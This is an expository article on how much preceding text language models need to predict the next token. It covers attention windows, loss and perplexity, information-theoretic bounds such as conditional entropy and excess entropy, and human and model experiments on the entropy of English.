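# How Much Preceding Text a Language Model Needs to Predict the Next Token

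## Next-token prediction, context windows and attention

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots and coding agents produce their output by repeatedly making this prediction, picking a continuation and appending it to the text. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models.

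A transformer can use a great deal of preceding text. The original LLaMA 7B, an open model from 2023, could take in about 1,500 English words, and developers now build models for inputs of a million tokens (word-sized pieces of text). Longer inputs take more memory and time, so it matters how much the distant text improves the prediction. Often it helps little. For example, the four words "as a matter of" are nearly enough to predict the fifth. But predicting the name of a character who left the story ten pages ago may require those earlier pages.

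### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, has about 152,000. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) measured 4.7 characters of English per token with the Qwen2.5 vocabulary in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) works out to about 4.2 bytes and 0.7 words per token. At that rate, 128 tokens hold roughly 90 English words. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, 128 tokens hold less than one average Tamil sentence, which takes 170 tokens, compared with 27 for the same sentence in English.

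At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. A lower loss is better, and the loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1.

In this example, a model predicts the last word of "Ana got into the car and turned the key in the ignition" from more and more of the preceding words, with each word treated as one token. The probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as it would be with real ones.

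| Text the model receives | Probability of "ignition" | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the | 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 |
| turned the key in the | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| Ana got into the car and turned the key in the | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Three extra words reduce the next-token loss by 4.6 nats because they rule out most nouns. Six more reduce it by another 1.8 nats because the word "car" shifts probability from "lock" to "ignition".

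Researchers usually evaluate a language model by its average loss per token over a long text, or by its perplexity, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines as the exponential of that average. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so an average loss of 3 nats, a perplexity of about 20, is like choosing among 20 options. Dividing nats by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives bits, so 3 nats per token is 4.33 bits per token. If tokens average 4.7 characters, that is 0.92 bits per character. If they average 4.2 characters, it is 1.03 bits per character, a worse result on the same text. Losses per token are therefore comparable only between models that share a vocabulary.

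Average loss can also obscure how much distant text matters for particular tokens. Suppose that text further back reduces the loss by 1.8 nats on one token in a hundred, like "ignition", and makes no difference to the other ninety-nine. The average loss falls by 0.018 nats and the perplexity by less than 2 percent. A model without access to the distant text would score almost as well on both measures but would still predict those tokens badly, and they may be the ones a user cares about.

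A model's measured performance also depends on how the evaluator divides the text. The context window is the maximum number of preceding tokens the model can use to predict the next one. If an evaluator cuts a long text into separate chunks, the first tokens of each chunk have almost nothing before them, and Hugging Face warns that this makes the perplexity worse than it should be. Sliding the window along the text avoids this by giving nearly every token close to the full context. Kaplan and colleagues, like many others, report the loss averaged over all positions of a 1,024-token input, where the average token has only about 512 tokens before it.

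### How attention brings in earlier tokens

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Mistral 7B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector.

The layer first multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token encodes what would be useful there, each key encodes what a token has to offer, and each value is the content the layer will pass on. (That gloss is a convenience. Training sets the matrices, and nothing forces them to mean anything so tidy.) The layer then takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every token so far, the current one included, and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length, which keeps the scores from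 growing with that length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally the layer adds up the values in those proportions:

o_t = Σ a_(t,s) · v_s, summed over all positions s from 1 to t

Here v_s is the value at position s, a_(t,s) is the weight of position s for the token at position t, and o_t is the result. Later tokens get no weight, since the model has to predict them. The transformer adds a projection of the result to the current token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. As DeLise and Cromelin (2026) point out in *Thinking Outside the Box*, attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. In practice, each layer runs several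 attention computations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices.

In full attention, the sum runs over every earlier token in the context window. In sliding-window attention, it runs only over the most recent w tokens, from position t−w+1 to t. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas, which differ only in the range of the sum. Many recent models are hybrids, which combine full-attention layers with layers that need less computation.

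Limiting attention to a window reduces computation. With full attention, token 1,000 needs 1,000 comparisons and token 100,000 needs 100,000, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues give the total as n²·d operations per layer for n tokens and vectors of length d, compared with r·n·d if each token attends only to a neighbourhood of r tokens. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this quadratic growth. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no substantially faster algorithm exists for softmax attention if the strong exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true.

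The quadratic growth of attention's computation hardly matters for short texts, because the rest of the network accounts for most of the computation. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the context-dependent part of the computation per token equals the rest only when the context has twelve times as many tokens as the model's vectors have numbers. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 49,000 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the context-dependent part is about 2 percent of the rest.

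Memory is a more immediate problem. A model generating text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. Kannekanti and colleagues ran three 7-billion-parameter models on a single 16 GB graphics card. The original LLaMA's cache took 512 KiB per token, and the model ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5's cache took only 56 KiB per token because attention heads in the same layer share keys and values. Its time per generated token rose from 48 milliseconds after 1,000 tokens of context to 185 milliseconds after 64,000, though about half of the increase came from the way the software copied the cache. Mistral 7B has a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, and from 4,000 tokens onward its time per generated token stayed at about 82 milliseconds and its cache at about half a gibibyte.

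### Three things "small context" can mean

People say that a model "only needs a small context" on the strength of quite different experiments.

One kind of experiment trains a short-window model, whose predictions can depend only on a small fixed number of preceding tokens, and tests it under the same limit. This is the fair way to measure how much a short context helps, because the model has adapted to it and uses all of its capacity on those few tokens. Kaplan and colleagues trained some transformers on inputs of just 8 tokens. On the first few tokens of a text, even modestly sized ones predicted better than the largest models trained on inputs of 1,024 tokens.

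It takes much less compute to use a model trained on long inputs and hide the earlier part of the text at test time. This truncation test measures how much that particular model relies on distant text. It can underestimate how much text is useful for prediction, because the model may make poor use of text that a better one would exploit. It can also overestimate it, because the cut may harm performance for reasons unrelated to lost information. Trained transformers tend to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of the input, whatever they are, apparently because the weight isn't needed elsewhere. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes how performance collapses when a sliding window moves past those tokens in a model trained with full attention, and how keeping them visible restores it. An evaluator who saw only the collapse might wrongly conclude that the model needed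 all the earlier text, when it needed only those first few tokens, whose content was irrelevant.

The result also depends on how the evaluator hides earlier text. Feeding the model only the last 512 tokens as a new input removes everything before them. Deleting old entries from the cache may leave some of the earlier information behind, because the model computed the remaining entries while the deleted ones were still there.

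The third usage concerns architecture. People often say a model has a small context when each of its layers has a window of 128 tokens, but the model's prediction can depend on text from well outside that window. Results for such models are therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor could do with only 128 tokens.

### Reach, and why it does not guarantee use

Information can travel further than one window because layers stack. With a window of w tokens, including the current one, a single layer can fetch information from at most w−1 tokens back. It fetches the output of the layer below, which has already drawn on up to w−1 tokens before that. Each layer adds another w−1, so L layers can carry information back at most L(w−1) tokens, which is the model's reach. For 24 layers with windows of 128, the reach is 24 × 127 = 3,048 tokens, or about 14,000 characters of English, compared with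 about 600 for a single layer. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with windows of 4,096, so the paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) gives it a "theoretical attention span" of about 131,000 tokens.

A reach of 3,000 tokens is theoretical because a detail from that far back has to pass through all 24 layers, and at each one it competes with 127 other tokens for space in a fixed-size vector. The model must also learn to relay the detail before anything in the nearby text shows that it is needed. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) notes that such multi-hop use of context is harder for a model to learn.

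*LT2* (2026) roughly estimates how quickly the signal fades. It assumes that attention spreads evenly over the window and that each layer keeps 95 percent of a token's vector and takes the other 5 percent from attention. Information that needs two hops then arrives at 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of its strength. If anything below 1 percent counts as lost, the useful distance is about one and a half windows, however many layers the model has. For windows of 128 tokens, that is fewer than 200 tokens, compared with a reach of 3,048. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* draws the same conclusion from the same two causes, dilution and the large share of each vector that passes through unchanged. Even attention is a strong assumption, though, because real attention heads can put most of their weight on a single token, and a model that did this at every hop would lose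 far less.

The experiments only partly support the pessimistic view. In a needle test, Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked Mistral 7B for it. The model returned the number in all 72 trials where it lay within 4,089 tokens of the end and in none of the 62 where it lay 4,098 or more away. With the same weights but the attention window switched off, the model succeeded at every position tested in 8,000-token prompts. The window therefore caused the failures, and the model's nominal reach of 131,000 tokens did not prevent them.

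DeLise and Cromelin obtained a different result from an instruction-tuned version of the same model. They limited five models to a rolling cache of 512 tokens and asked for a secret code that had just dropped out of it. They scored four possible answers, so chance was 25 percent. Mistral 7B was right 97 percent of the time, Meta's Muse Glimmer 100 percent, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model 32 percent. When the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the cache, Mistral's average fell to 54 percent, even with the instruction that defined the code fairly close to it, while Muse Glimmer's average was still 95 percent.

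These findings may be compatible, because picking one of four answers takes at most 2 bits of information, while writing out a five-digit number takes more than 16. A weak signal passed from layer to layer could be enough to pick the answer but not to reproduce the number. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also differ in window size, filler and model tuning. But it fits the fading that *LT2* predicts, and it suggests that whether a model can use text from beyond its window depends on how much of that text the task requires.

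How much preceding text a language model needs involves two questions. The first is whether a short-window model can match a larger transformer on average loss. That depends on how good the model is and on the conditional entropy, which is the lowest loss any predictor could reach from the last k tokens alone. The second is what information only distant text can supply, such as a name, number or definition that even a perfect predictor could not recover from nearby text.

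## What information theory says about looking further back

Even the best possible predictor would sometimes guess the next token wrong, and it would do so more often if it saw less of the preceding text. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, sets a limit on how well any model with a short window can predict. Under some conditions, it also guarantees that such a model can predict almost as well as one that sees more text, but language may not meet those conditions.

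### The lowest loss a window allows

The conditional entropy at k, written H_k, is the average loss of an ideal predictor that sees only the last k tokens but knows the true probability p of every continuation:

H_k = average of −log p(next token | last k tokens)

The "true probability" is an idealization. It treats text as the output of a random source whose statistics are the same throughout, and nobody knows those statistics for English.

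H_k never rises as k grows. A predictor that receives one more token can do as well as before without using it, so the best predictor with k+1 tokens is at least as good as the best with k. This is true only on average. In the example of Ana and the ignition, the word "car" would have made the prediction worse if the sentence had ended in "lock". As k grows, H_k approaches a limit, H_∞, which is the randomness that no amount of preceding text removes. Structure outside the window looks like extra randomness, hence the title of Crutchfield and Feldman's study of how H_k approaches this limit, *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*.

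A real model with a k-token window predicts with its own probabilities, q. Its average loss is H_k plus the average of log(p/q). This second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from using q instead of the true probabilities, p, and it is never negative. More parameters, data or training can reduce it to zero at best, so no k-token model of any size can have an average loss below H_k.

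Suppose H_128 were 2.4 nats for some collection of text. If a transformer that sees 8,000 tokens reached a loss of 2.3 nats, no model with a 128-token window could match it. If the transformer only reached 2.5 nats, a good enough 128-token model could beat it, because the transformer's errors would add more to its loss than the extra context could remove.

This argument is hard to apply to real models because nobody can measure a lower bound on H_k. The loss of a trained k-token model gives only an upper bound. If a short-window model matches the loss of a larger transformer, then the short window is enough to reach that loss. If it doesn't, the window may be too short, or the model may be making poor use of it. For a model with sliding-window attention, the floor depends on how far back information can travel through all the layers combined, so a model with 128-token windows in every layer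 could in principle still have a loss below H_128.

### When a short window is nearly enough

The gap between H_k and H_∞ depends on I, the mutual information between past and future text. I is the total reduction in loss on all future text from knowing all the text so far. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) that if I is finite, the best predictor with a window of I/ε tokens has a loss within ε of the best predictor that sees the entire past.

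For a source with constant statistics, the proof is short. Imagine two ideal readers who start predicting a very long text from somewhere in the middle. One has read everything up to that point and the other has read nothing. On the first token, the newcomer expects a loss of H_0 and the other reader a loss of H_∞. After k tokens, the newcomer's expected loss has fallen to H_k. The newcomer's total disadvantage is therefore

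(H_0 − H_∞) + (H_1 − H_∞) + (H_2 − H_∞) + … = I

Crutchfield and Feldman call this sum the excess entropy and show that it equals the mutual information I. Since the gaps never grow, each of the first k+1 terms is at least H_k − H_∞. These terms sum to at most I, so H_k − H_∞ is at most I/(k+1), slightly tighter than I/k. Sharan and colleagues get I/k by averaging over blocks of text, and their result does not require the text's statistics to be constant.

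Intuitively, when a model predicts a token badly because it can't see the earlier text, the actual token provides information about that text. There are only I nats of this information, so large errors of this kind eventually stop. If I = 50 nats, a window of 1,000 tokens would be enough to come within 0.05 nats of the best possible loss, or about 5 percent in perplexity. Coming within 0.01 nats would take at most 5,000 tokens.

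The value of looking further back depends on how much information the past holds about the future, however far back that information lies. For example, a source might endlessly repeat a loop of 1,024 binary digits, arranged so that every string of ten digits occurs exactly once. With nine or fewer digits of context, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so H_0 to H_9 are all 1 bit. Ten digits reveal the position in the loop and therefore the next digit, so H_10 is zero even though the loop repeats only every 1,024 digits. The gaps between H_0 to H_9 and this final value of zero add up to 10 bits, which is the information needed to identify one of 1,024 positions.

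The loop is a simple hidden Markov model, a source that moves among n hidden states and emits a token from each. The current state contains all the past information relevant to the future, and identifying one of n states takes at most log n nats, so I is at most log n. A window of (log n)/ε tokens is therefore enough, even if the source never leaves its initial state.

In a document with a fixed theme, the opening sentence stays relevant throughout, but recent words indicate the theme almost as well. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives the example of friends who go to a bar, talk for a while and then order a drink. Without the word "bar" in its context, a model might predict that they order a three-course menu. Suppose each document has one of a million themes, and each token is drawn independently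 from that theme's word frequencies. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and 13.8 divided by 276 is 0.05, so the last 276 tokens are enough to come within 0.05 nats of the best loss.

The theorem is about average loss, which can hide bad predictions of the few tokens that depend on distant text. Sharan and colleagues read it partly as a criticism of that measure. They suggest testing predictions only at selected positions, much as a question-answering task does, or giving more weight to rare words. To show what an average can hide, they cite *Sunspring*, a short film scripted by a neural network, in which most sentences make sense but there is no plot.

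Small average gaps add up over a long text. A model that loses 0.01 nats per token assigns a typical 10,000-token text a probability e^100 times lower than the ideal predictor does. This can matter when a model generates text. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) analyzes synthetic languages whose texts are generated by a tree-shaped process. A predictor that sees only a window of preceding text needs that window to grow in proportion to the text's length to generate such texts faithfully. In one of the languages, a predictor with a bounded window almost always breaks the rules somewhere in the text. A reasoning model can instead generate these texts faithfully with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of their length.

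### The price in training data

The theorem guarantees that a good short-window predictor exists, but finding it can be hard. The direct method is to count what followed each possible window in the training data. However, the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs, 33 trillion triples and 3.4 × 10^22 sequences of five. According to Kong and colleagues, unless the probabilities have some structure that a method can exploit, the error of such counts is at least about W^r/T, where W is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, r the number in the window and T the number in the text.

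Sharan and colleagues show that, for some hidden Markov models, every efficient algorithm needs an amount of data exponential in (log n)/ε, if a conjecture about the hardness of certain logic problems is true. They also prove that the window cannot be much shorter than the length given in the theorem, even with unlimited computation.

These worst cases don't look much like language. They rely on parity, which is whether a set of earlier symbols contains an odd or even number of ones, so changing any symbol in the set reverses the answer. A typo rarely has such a large effect on a sentence. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar continuations, so a network that represents them with similar vectors can apply what it learned from one phrase to another it has never seen. Kong and colleagues build this kind of similarity into their model of text to derive better guarantees for transformers.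 Exponential scaling is therefore a serious objection to counting, but a much weaker one to neural networks with short windows.

### Why the guarantee may fail for language

A more basic difficulty is that I may be infinite for language. Shannon had estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined those estimates. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011), he saw about a dozen points on a "straightish line" and conjectured that the entropy of a block of n characters grows roughly as √n. The data went up to only 100 characters.

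Taken literally, the conjecture means that the entropy per character falls to zero, so a reader with enough context could predict text perfectly. Most later work uses a relaxed version that allows some randomness to remain. In this version, the information shared by two adjacent blocks of n tokens grows as n^c, for some c between 0 and 1.

To see the consequences for short windows, suppose the entropy of n tokens is H_∞·n + A·n^c, where A is a constant. Two separate blocks of n tokens have twice that entropy. A single block of 2n tokens has less, by A·(2 − 2^c)·n^c, which is the information its two halves share. H_k is the entropy added by one more token, so for large k it exceeds H_∞ by about A·c·k^(c−1). This gap shrinks to zero as k grows, but so slowly that the sum of the gaps over all k is infinite. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* therefore calls every such source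 "infinitary".

Sharan and colleagues' guarantee then sets no limit on the gap for unlimited text. For texts of limited length, I is finite but grows with the length, and so does the window the guarantee requires. The gap at 128 tokens could still be small, but each further improvement takes more context. When I is finite, doubling the window at least halves the guaranteed maximum gap. If c is 0.5, halving the actual gap takes four times as much context, and if c is 0.8, it takes 32 times as much.

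Some sources with long-range structure behave differently. If a source has a fixed number of unknown parameters, a reader gradually learns them, and the information shared between past and future grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Nemenman (2000), in *Information Theory and Learning*, distinguished this case from power-law growth, where there is always substantially more to learn, and saw "hints" that language might follow a power law. Dębowski connects power-law growth to texts that repeatedly describe an inexhaustibly complicated world, so that what a reader learns about it from one chapter helps to predict the next. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a similar power law from randomly generated grammars, on the assumption that the slow improvement comes from uncertainty about the grammar's rules.

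The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart in practice. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) points out that the Lempel–Ziv code, a popular compression method, gives roughly power-law estimates both for natural language and for sources known to have a fixed number of parameters. A different code gave power-law growth only for language. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) summarizes Hilberg's conjecture as steady improvement with no floor in the measured range. The phrase "in the measured range" is important because no finite measurement can rule out that the improvement stops beyond that range.

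### Shared information and the memory it requires

Large language models offer a better way to estimate shared information, because their probabilities can stand in for the true ones. In *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) split passages from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919 into halves. They measured how much better LLaMA 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, predicted the second half when it could also see the first. As a check, they used a second estimator that compares true pairs of halves with shuffled ones. With both estimators, shared information grew as a power of passage length across thousands of tokens. With unequal cuts, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the text, the cut and the estimator.

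These exponents are probably too low. The second half often begins mid-sentence, and the model assigns low probability to such openings, which inflates the apparent benefit of the first half in short passages. Chen and colleagues corrected for this on the first two tokens. In long passages the benefit is underestimated, because the model misses some of the connections between the halves. Estimates made with the smaller LLaMA 3.1 70B showed less shared information at long lengths than those made with the 405B version, as one would expect if weaker models miss more connections.

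Chen and colleagues then derive the long-context language modeling condition, or L2M. A model can use earlier text only through its stored state, so the shared information it can capture is at most proportional to the size of that state, plus a small constant. If shared information grows as n^c, the state must grow at least as fast for the model to capture all of it. The cache of a full-attention transformer grows in proportion to n, which is more than enough. Recurrent networks and state space models, which compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state, can meet the condition only if developers make the models larger as texts get longer. The same reasoning applies to a transformer with only sliding-window layers, since its cache stops growing once the windows are full.

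To test this, they trained GPT-2-style transformers and Mamba models, a type of state space model, on 4,096-token passages from the book collection. A 125-million-parameter transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba predicted about equally well early in the passage, but the transformer predicted better later on. A 355-million-parameter transformer was worse than a 790-million-parameter Mamba at first but matched it by the end. On synthetic data with known probabilities, the smaller Mamba models also fell further from the ideal predictor as sequences got longer, while the transformers did not.

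The experiments are consistent with the condition, but storage space probably isn't what limits these models. One of the fits for unequal cuts is 2.01·L^0.79 nats for a passage of L tokens. Extrapolated to a million tokens, well beyond the measured range, it gives about 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. The sliding-window cache that Kannekanti and colleagues measured for Mistral 7B holds about half a gibibyte, over 25,000 times as much. No model uses its cache that efficiently, and the theorem gives only an upper limit on what a state can hold. Even so, learning which details to keep is probably the harder problem. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good prediction.

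### How training data limits the useful context

A model can benefit from distant text only if it can learn from its training data how that text affects what comes next. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use this idea and two measurements of the text to predict how the loss falls as the training set grows.

The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They measure how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart than chance would predict, and find that the strongest pattern fades roughly as n^(−b). In a training set of P tokens, random fluctuations in these frequencies have a size of about 1/√P. A pattern is detectable only if it stands out from the fluctuations, so the greatest usable distance, or horizon, grows as

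n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2b))

The estimates of b are 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.94 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With these values, ten times as much data makes the horizon about 3.7 times as long for the stories and 3.4 times as long for the articles.

The second measurement is how quickly the conditional entropy falls with context. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that H_n − H_∞ shrinks as n^(−g), which is Hilberg's relaxed conjecture in another form, with g equal to 1 − c. If a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, its remaining excess loss comes mainly from the text beyond it. Substituting the horizon for n gives

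loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−g/(2b))

The predicted exponents are 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText. The researchers compared them with the losses of transformers they trained from scratch on different amounts of data. Fits to the first eight points of the learning curves gave 0.173 to 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.147 to 0.161 for WikiText. This is good agreement, given that the researchers did not adjust either predicted exponent to match the learning curves. It also suggests that a long context window helps a model little when it is trained on a small dataset, which is one reason the best training window can depend on the amount of data.

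The value of g is 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. If the gap keeps shrinking at these rates, halving it takes 2^(1/g) times as much context, or about 8 times as much for TinyStories and 14 times for WikiText. Starting from 128 tokens, the first halving would require about 1,100 tokens for TinyStories and 1,750 for WikiText, and the second would require about 9,100 and 24,000. A short-window model would capture most of the easy gains, but a model that looks further back could always predict somewhat better.

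Very short contexts are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. H_n can't be estimated by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues used the loss of their best-trained transformer after n tokens, which is an upper bound. For TinyStories they fitted n = 1 to 16. For WikiText they used only the first three points, because the loss at longer contexts was still falling as they added data. Different architectures gave similar curves, which is some evidence that g is a property of the text, but not that it stays the same at 1,000 tokens.

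They also appear to have fitted the power law to the loss itself, without subtracting H_∞. If H_∞ is well above zero, the gap shrinks faster than g implies. Suppose the loss falls from 4 nats at n = 1 to 1.62 at n = 16, an exponent of 0.325. If H_∞ is 1 nat, the gap falls from 3 nats to 0.62, an exponent of about 0.57. Halving the gap would then take 3.4 times as much context instead of 8. The factors of 8 and 14 are better read as an illustration of a slow power law than as estimates for English.

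The theory's other assumptions may not hold at larger scales. Its tests covered horizons of a few tens of tokens, and most of the stories are no longer than 200 tokens. In WikiText, correlations decay differently beyond about 32 tokens, so the value of b describes only short distances. The theory also assumes that models quickly learn to predict well from everything within the horizon. This held for contexts of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style model trained on the stories, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and for models that count word sequences. They leave open whether it holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

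Correlations between pairs of tokens may also be a poor guide to how far back a model needs to look. Chen and colleagues describe a source that picks one token at random and repeats it forever. Tokens a million places apart are perfectly correlated, yet a window of one token is enough to predict the next. They also construct two families of sequences whose pairwise dependence fades at the same rate, but the information shared between long blocks grows as a power of the length in one and only logarithmically in the other. A horizon based on pairs could also be too short, if a model can learn from combinations of tokens before any single pair stands out from the noise. Cagnetta and colleagues mention that convolutional networks do better than the paper's theory predicts on some artificial hierarchical data, because the networks apply the same learned pattern at every position.

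## How predictability rises with the amount of text seen

Counting letter sequences works only for contexts of a few letters, so to measure how quickly prediction improves with longer contexts, researchers first tested people who knew English and now test language models trained on it. Both improve mostly over the first few dozen characters. Models keep improving slowly over thousands more, and researchers still disagree about why.

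### People guessing letters

Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), took 100 passages of fifteen letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and had a reader guess each passage letter by letter, counting the space as a letter. She guessed each letter until she was right, then moved on to the next. In a similar test, she had already seen about 100 letters before she began guessing. She could consult a dictionary and tables of common letter combinations. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019), say she was Shannon's wife and the only subject.

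The experiment turns a passage into a list of numbers: 1 for a letter she got at the first guess, 2 for the second guess and so on. The list holds all the information in the passage, since an exact copy of the reader could recover the text by making the same guesses and stopping at each number. The entropy of the letters therefore has to fit the frequencies of the numbers. If q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses, then

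Σ i·(q_i − q_(i+1))·log₂ i ≤ entropy in bits per letter ≤ −Σ q_i·log₂ q_i

Suppose a reader gets 80 percent of letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. Every letter might be an 80:20 choice between two candidates, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60 percent of the letters might be certain and the other 40 percent a coin toss between two candidates, which gives 0.4 bits. Both cases produce the same guess counts, and their entropies are the upper and lower bounds. More data would not bring the bounds closer together, because the counts record the order of the guesses but not the reader's confidence in them.

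These are some of Shannon's results. He calculated the first two rows from letter frequencies.

| Letters already known | Right at the first guess | Lower bound, bits per letter | Upper bound, bits per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 67% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| about 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The upper bound is valid however badly the reader guesses. The proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal reader, though Shannon argued from rough calculations that the bound was also safe for a human one. Mahoney simulated the guessing game with a simple letter-based model of known entropy to see where the true entropy tends to fall between the bounds. With five letters of context, the entropy was 1.97 bits and the bounds were 1.30 and 2.32, so the entropy was about two thirds of the way from the lower bound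 to the upper. If the entropy of real English is no more than 60 percent of the way up, it is about 1 bit or less at 100 letters.

Shannon's experiment has no measurements between 14 letters and about 100, and none beyond, although people often cite it for a plateau at around 100 letters. With 7 to 14 letters known, the upper bound stays around 2.0 bits with no clear trend, so those measurements alone could have suggested a plateau at seven letters. Shannon thought structure across paragraphs and chapters might make English still more predictable, but warned that estimates at such lengths would become erratic and depend more on the type of text. Hilberg later interpreted the same data as a decline that never levels off.

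Later experiments with people disagreed about where the improvement stops. In 1955 Burton and Licklider gave readers much longer passages from novels and found that they improved little beyond about 32 letters. Ren and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Moradi and colleagues in which a single reader also stopped improving at 32 letters, reaching about 1.6 bits.

Ren and colleagues then ran the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The share of correct first guesses rose from under 20 percent with no context to nearly 80 percent at 100 letters, which is evidence that predictability keeps rising past 32 letters. However, some of the rise at later positions may come from the design. Each participant had only as many guesses as the sentence had letters, so people who guessed badly or drew a hard sentence ran out before the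 end. More than 85 percent were still guessing at letter 70, but the number dropped quickly after that, so the improvement up to letter 70 is more reliable.

Ren and colleagues also used their large experiment to check how much sample size matters. When they drew only 100 sessions at a time, about as many as Shannon had, their estimates of the upper bound with unlimited context mostly ranged from 1.12 to 1.47 bits and averaged 1.34. With 1,000 sessions, the average was 1.41. Small samples tend to miss the rare letters that take many guesses, so Shannon's 1.3 bits may be a little low. Their main estimate, 1.22 bits, is even lower, but it comes from the 1,000 best sessions. Selecting those sessions removes inattentive participants but also favours easy sentences and lucky guesses. Ren and colleagues don't rule out that the entropy eventually falls to zero as the context grows.

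Asking people to bet on the next character measures their confidence, which counting their guesses does not. In 1978 Cover and King had people divide a stake among the 27 possible next characters. If they bet a fraction b of the stake on the correct character, the stake was multiplied by 27b. Subtracting the average logarithmic growth of the stake from log 27 gives the average of −log b, which is the loss used to evaluate language models. Debowski (2018) gives the theorem that, in the long run, no betting strategy can bring this average below the true entropy rate.

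According to Ren and colleagues, twelve people betting on 75 characters of the Jefferson biography scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and two people betting on 220 characters of a psychology book scored 1.26 and 1.30. Pooling bets on the Jefferson text gave 1.25 bits, which *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) compares with Shannon's 1.3. These figures are averages over a whole passage, so they reveal little about how the loss changes with context. The method is also exhausting, and most participants gave up when Ren and colleagues tried it online.

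### Language models as the instrument

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can record these probabilities for contexts far too long for a human experiment. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, did this with four transformers. Three were public models: OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta and Qwen3 8B from Alibaba. They trained the fourth themselves, with 1.7 billion parameters and at most a hundredth as much data as the others. Their nine collections of text included web pages, two versions of Wikipedia, BBC news, stories with summaries and analyses, and two sets of poems.

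For the main measurement, the researchers took web pages of at least 4,096 tokens from C4, a large public collection. They cut up to 100 characters from the start of each page, recorded the loss at every position, and averaged over 30,000 pages. The results are in bits per character because the four models split text into tokens differently. The researchers' own model could take only 2,048 tokens, so they tested it at that length.

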